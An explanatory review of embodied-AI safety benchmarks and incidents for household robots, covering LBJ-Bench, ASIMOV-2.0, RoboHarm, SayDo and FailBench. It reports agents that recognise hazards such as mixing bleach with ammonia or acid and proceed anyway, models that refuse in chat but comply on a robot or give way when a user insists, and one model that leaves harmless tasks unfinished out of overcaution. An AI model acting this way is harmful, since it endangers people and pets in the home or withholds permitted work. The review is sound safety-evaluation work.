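| What the notes show | Share of harmful episodes |
|---|---|
| No mention of the victim or the hazard | 48.7% |
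| A correct mention, but no sign of seeing a danger | 26.2% |
| Awareness of a danger, but the agent went ahead | 16.3% |
| A misreading, such as thinking that a lit stove is off | 8.7% |

If these labels reflect the real causes, better object detection alone would not make household robots safe, because correcting every misreading would prevent fewer than one harmful episode in eleven. However, an agent may notice a baby without mentioning her in a short note. Reminding agents in the prompt that the people, babies and animals in the images are living beings cut harm from 37.4 to 30.4 per cent, which suggests that attention is at least part of the problem.

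### When a low harm rate means little

Qwen3-VL-235B caused the least harm of the twelve agents, but it completed only 8.3 per cent of the safe tasks. One way to correct for this is to exclude failed episodes and calculate the share of the rest that ended in harm. This share is 47 per cent for Qwen3-VL-235B, slightly worse than GPT-6 Astra's 41 per cent. Gemma 4 31B caused harm in only 16.5 per cent of all episodes, but because it never refused, its corrected rate is 100 per cent. The comparison is rough because excluding failures removes weak agents' results from the harder scenes.

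The eight VLA models show the same problem more clearly. They can refuse only by staying still, which they almost never did. The five released models failed in at least 79 per cent of hazardous episodes. Chang and colleagues trained three of these five further, on 540 demonstrations that contained no hazards.

| Model | Safe tasks completed, before and after | Harm, before and after |
|---|---|---|
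| OpenVLA | 0% → 16.7% | 1.1% → 11.0% |
| π₀ | 0% → 33.3% | 2.0% → 13.8% |
| π₀.₅ | 19.4% → 38.9% | 19.0% → 34.6% |

The demonstrations taught the models to put harmless objects, such as toy cars, on or beside things, including a baby. Learning to put a toy car beside a baby also makes a model better at putting a medicine bottle there, and nothing in the training showed it that the bottle is more dangerous. A low harm rate measured on a clumsy robot is therefore no evidence that a more capable successor will be safe.

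The simulator has no heat, fire or breakage, so "harm" means that the robot created a dangerous arrangement. Each hazardous scene also has only one definition of harm, so an agent that knocked a glass off the table while failing to close the microwave would count as having failed, not as having caused harm. The images also look artificial, and agents often called the baby a doll unless the prompt told them that everything was real.

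Ninety-one scenes are also too few to show that a model rarely fails. By the rule of three, a model that caused no harm in any of them could still cause harm in up to 3 per cent of similar scenes. If a million robots each received one such instruction a month, that rate would mean about 30,000 harmful actions a month.

### Written answers

Benchmarks that grade written answers can cover far more situations for the same money. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) presents ASIMOV-2.0, a benchmark that draws on injury reports from American hospitals. In one scenario, a three-year-old has one of his grandmother's pills in his mouth. The model has to choose the most likely injury, judge its severity and decide whether a proposed action would help.

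Three leading models of September 2025 chose the correct injury in an average of 92.3 per cent of the written scenarios, but the top score for judging the effect of an action was 74 per cent. GPT-5 was 40 percentage points less accurate at recognising risks in generated videos than in text, and Claude Opus 4.1 was 27 points less accurate. One part of the benchmark is closer to robot control. The model is given an image and a robot's limits, and must point to objects the robot could safely handle. Models broke the limits in 38.6 to 75 per cent of cases.

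These models are now old, but the pattern fits LBJ-Bench. Written tests are good at finding gaps in a model's knowledge, and a model that can't identify a pill as a choking hazard is unfit to look after a toddler. But passing these tests does not show that the model will apply this knowledge while controlling a robot arm.

### Real robots

*Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that refuse harmful requests in text also refuse them when controlling a physical two-armed robot. Its benchmark, RoboHarm, has five tasks, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner or a lithium power bank in water. Six models refused 72 per cent of the text requests. When the models controlled the robot by commanding gripper positions, they refused in 18 per cent of 612 trials. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every text request but never refused on the physical robot.

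In a simulated copy of the scenes, the six models refused in 19 per cent of trials, almost the same rate as on the real robot. Three models that instead commanded joint angles refused in 41 per cent of 252 physical trials and 31 per cent in simulation. These results give some support to simulated benchmarks, but the trials covered only five hand-picked tasks with one wording each, and they measured refusals, not injuries or damage.

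Sun and colleagues report a different main cause from the one in LBJ-Bench. They found that models most often missed the hazard because they misidentified an object, as when two models described a doll as a white bag or a bag of pink food. Part of the disagreement is about categories, since Chang and colleagues count hazards that the agent never mentions and hazards that it misreads as separate categories. A better camera might help a model that mistakes a doll for a bag, but not one that reads the labels correctly and proceeds anyway. Claude Fable 5.1 read the labels on the bleach and the ammonia in 21 of 22 trials and still tried to pour them together in 18 of those 21.

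### The same model, two verdicts

A third benchmark, *SayDo* (Alt, 2026), tests six models on eleven laboratory and household tasks in several forms, from a chat question about an imagined robot to control of a simulated arm. Unsafe actions rose from 14 per cent of episodes in chat to 47 per cent in the simulator. The whole increase came from three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Claude Fable 5.2 and two OpenAI models showed no measurable increase.

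GPT-6 Astra acted unsafely in at most 10 per cent of hazardous episodes in any form of Alt's tasks, compared with 39.2 per cent in LBJ-Bench. It also left 28 per cent of the harmless tasks unfinished when it controlled the robot. The model therefore looks overcautious in one benchmark and reckless in the other. The tasks differ, and some of the clues in SayDo are in text, such as laboratory records. Because a harm rate depends on the model's commands, prompt and scenes as well as the model itself, a robot maker can't use a published rate for its own robot.

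When controlling a robot step by step, Alt's models mentioned the hazard before acting in 55 per cent of unsafe episodes. Before pouring bleach into hydrochloric acid, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wrote that the mixture would release chlorine gas and that it would mention this in its report afterwards.

Alt also had a scripted user insist whenever a model declined. Claude Fable 5.2 carried out the original instruction in 2 of 220 such episodes and complied after the user insisted in another 54. Most models that gave way did so after a simple reassurance that contained no new facts about the hazard. Families will insist, so a test that stops at the first refusal makes a robot look safer than it is.

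### Staying safe when a task fails

A robot that stops halfway through a task can still be dangerous, for example if it is holding a pan of hot oil. In *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026) argue that a robot should keep to its safety requirements in unfamiliar situations even when it can't complete its task. In their main example, a robot has to move a desk lamp whose cord is caught around the handle of a glass pitcher. The arm never touches the pitcher, so a collision check detects no problem, but the cord drags the pitcher off the table.

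One proposal is to test such cases in pairs. In one pair, the request and the positions of the lamp and pitcher stay the same and only the cord changes, so a robot that behaves identically both times has missed the connection. Another proposed pair tests memory by interrupting the robot while it rinses paint from a folded cloth, then later asking it to wipe a pale chair. The cloth may still have paint on it even if the task record lists it as cleaned.

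The proposal has no experimental results yet. It also assumes that the robot still has enough information, time and control to do something safe, which is a big assumption if its camera fails while it is carrying boiling water past a child. If a failure during a task would leave the robot with no safe response, the maker can forbid that task, much as a car maker narrows the ODD.

A robot can also plan its movements so that a failure would do less harm. In *Failing Gracefully*, Nguyen, Ghani and colleagues (2026) calculate the impact of a failure by multiplying the probability of harm to each nearby thing by the severity of that harm, then adding up the results. Their planner looks for a path that minimises this impact together with the cost of the movement. Suppose a dropped cup would have a 50 per cent chance of landing on a laptop with severity 10. Moving the cup over a tea towel with severity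 2 and the same chance of being hit would cut the impact from 5 to 1, which may be worth a slightly longer path.

Nguyen and colleagues built a simulator, FailBench, that can inject faults such as a dead joint, a noisy sensor, a weak grip or a loss of power. They tested only dropped objects, on four paths of one robot arm. They estimated the probability of harm from how much the carried object overlapped other objects when seen from above, then simulated each path 60 times with a 25 per cent chance of a drop.

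| Path | Movement cost | Predicted impact | Impact in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.567 | 0.347 | 3.33 |
| 2 | 1.280 | 0.430 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 1.359 | 0.363 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 1.958 | 0.236 | 0.27 |

The method correctly picked the safest and the most dangerous path. But it rated path 1 slightly safer than path 3, although path 1 did about eight times as much harm in simulation. With only about 15 drops per path, chance could explain some of this mismatch. The overlap calculation also ignores how objects bounce and roll. The method needs to know what every object is and how badly it could be damaged, so in a real home it would depend on the same perception that may have failed.

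### A kick in Xinjiang

In June 2026, a video spread of a humanoid robot kicking a child in the stomach at a public demonstration in China's Xinjiang region. The robot was a Unitree G1, which weighs roughly 70 pounds (32 kilograms), and the child was not seriously injured (Prada, 2026, *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration*). Kowal (2026, *Robot kopnął dziecko podczas pokazu*) and Ulanoff (2026, *I just watched a robot kick a child and I'm over it*) both call the kick accidental, and Kowal says it happened during a martial-arts show.

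None of these accounts establishes the cause. According to the subheading of Prada's article, engineers said that the robot worked "as intended", but the article names no engineer and gives no evidence for this. The robot may have failed to detect the child, or an operator may have triggered the kick at the wrong moment. Or the robot may have been playing back a fixed routine without checking whether anyone was in reach. In that case there was no perception error to fix, and a barrier around the stage would have been the obvious remedy. Investigators would need the robot's logs to tell these explanations apart.

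### Standards and makers' evidence

The main safety standard for robots in homes is ISO 13482, whose current edition dates from 2014. It covers hazards that personal-care robots pose to people and, where relevant, to domestic animals and property. A new edition for service robots was still in the final stage of approval in September 2026, according to Le Fil Robotique's summary of a guide by *Robot Magazine*. Other ISO documents, on legged movement and on data for humanoids, were still in preparation.

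Legged robots need separate rules because cutting the power, the usual emergency stop for a machine, can make them fall over. If a 32-kilogram humanoid collapses and its centre of mass drops half a metre, it releases nearly 900 times the energy of the moving vacuum in the earlier example. A draft standard, ISO 25785-1, covers robots that have to balance actively, but only industrial ones. The same humanoid could be covered by one standard in a factory and another in a kitchen, because the standard depends on how the buyer uses the robot. ISO 25785-1 had no publication date, so the EU's Machinery Regulation will apply before makers have a finished standard for showing that a walking robot complies with it.

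*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and also found that standards lag behind the technology. Most of the studies dealt with physical safety, such as avoiding collisions and coping with falls.

*Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* (Koetsier, 2026) reports large advance orders for robots from Agility Robotics, Boston Dynamics and 1X that will work alongside people. It cites no perception test results from any of the three. Erikk Cass of iMerit, which sells data services, told Koetsier that humanoid makers are about a decade behind driverless-car companies in collecting and learning from failures. Cass has an obvious interest in saying so, but he and Koetsier are right that a polished demonstration doesn't show how a robot will handle rare situations.

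To support a claim that its robot is safe in homes, a maker would have to publish test results for a named software version, from homes not used in its training. The results should include how often the robot failed to detect a child or pet within reach of its arms, how many hazardous instructions it carried out, including after the user insisted, and how many harmless instructions it completed.
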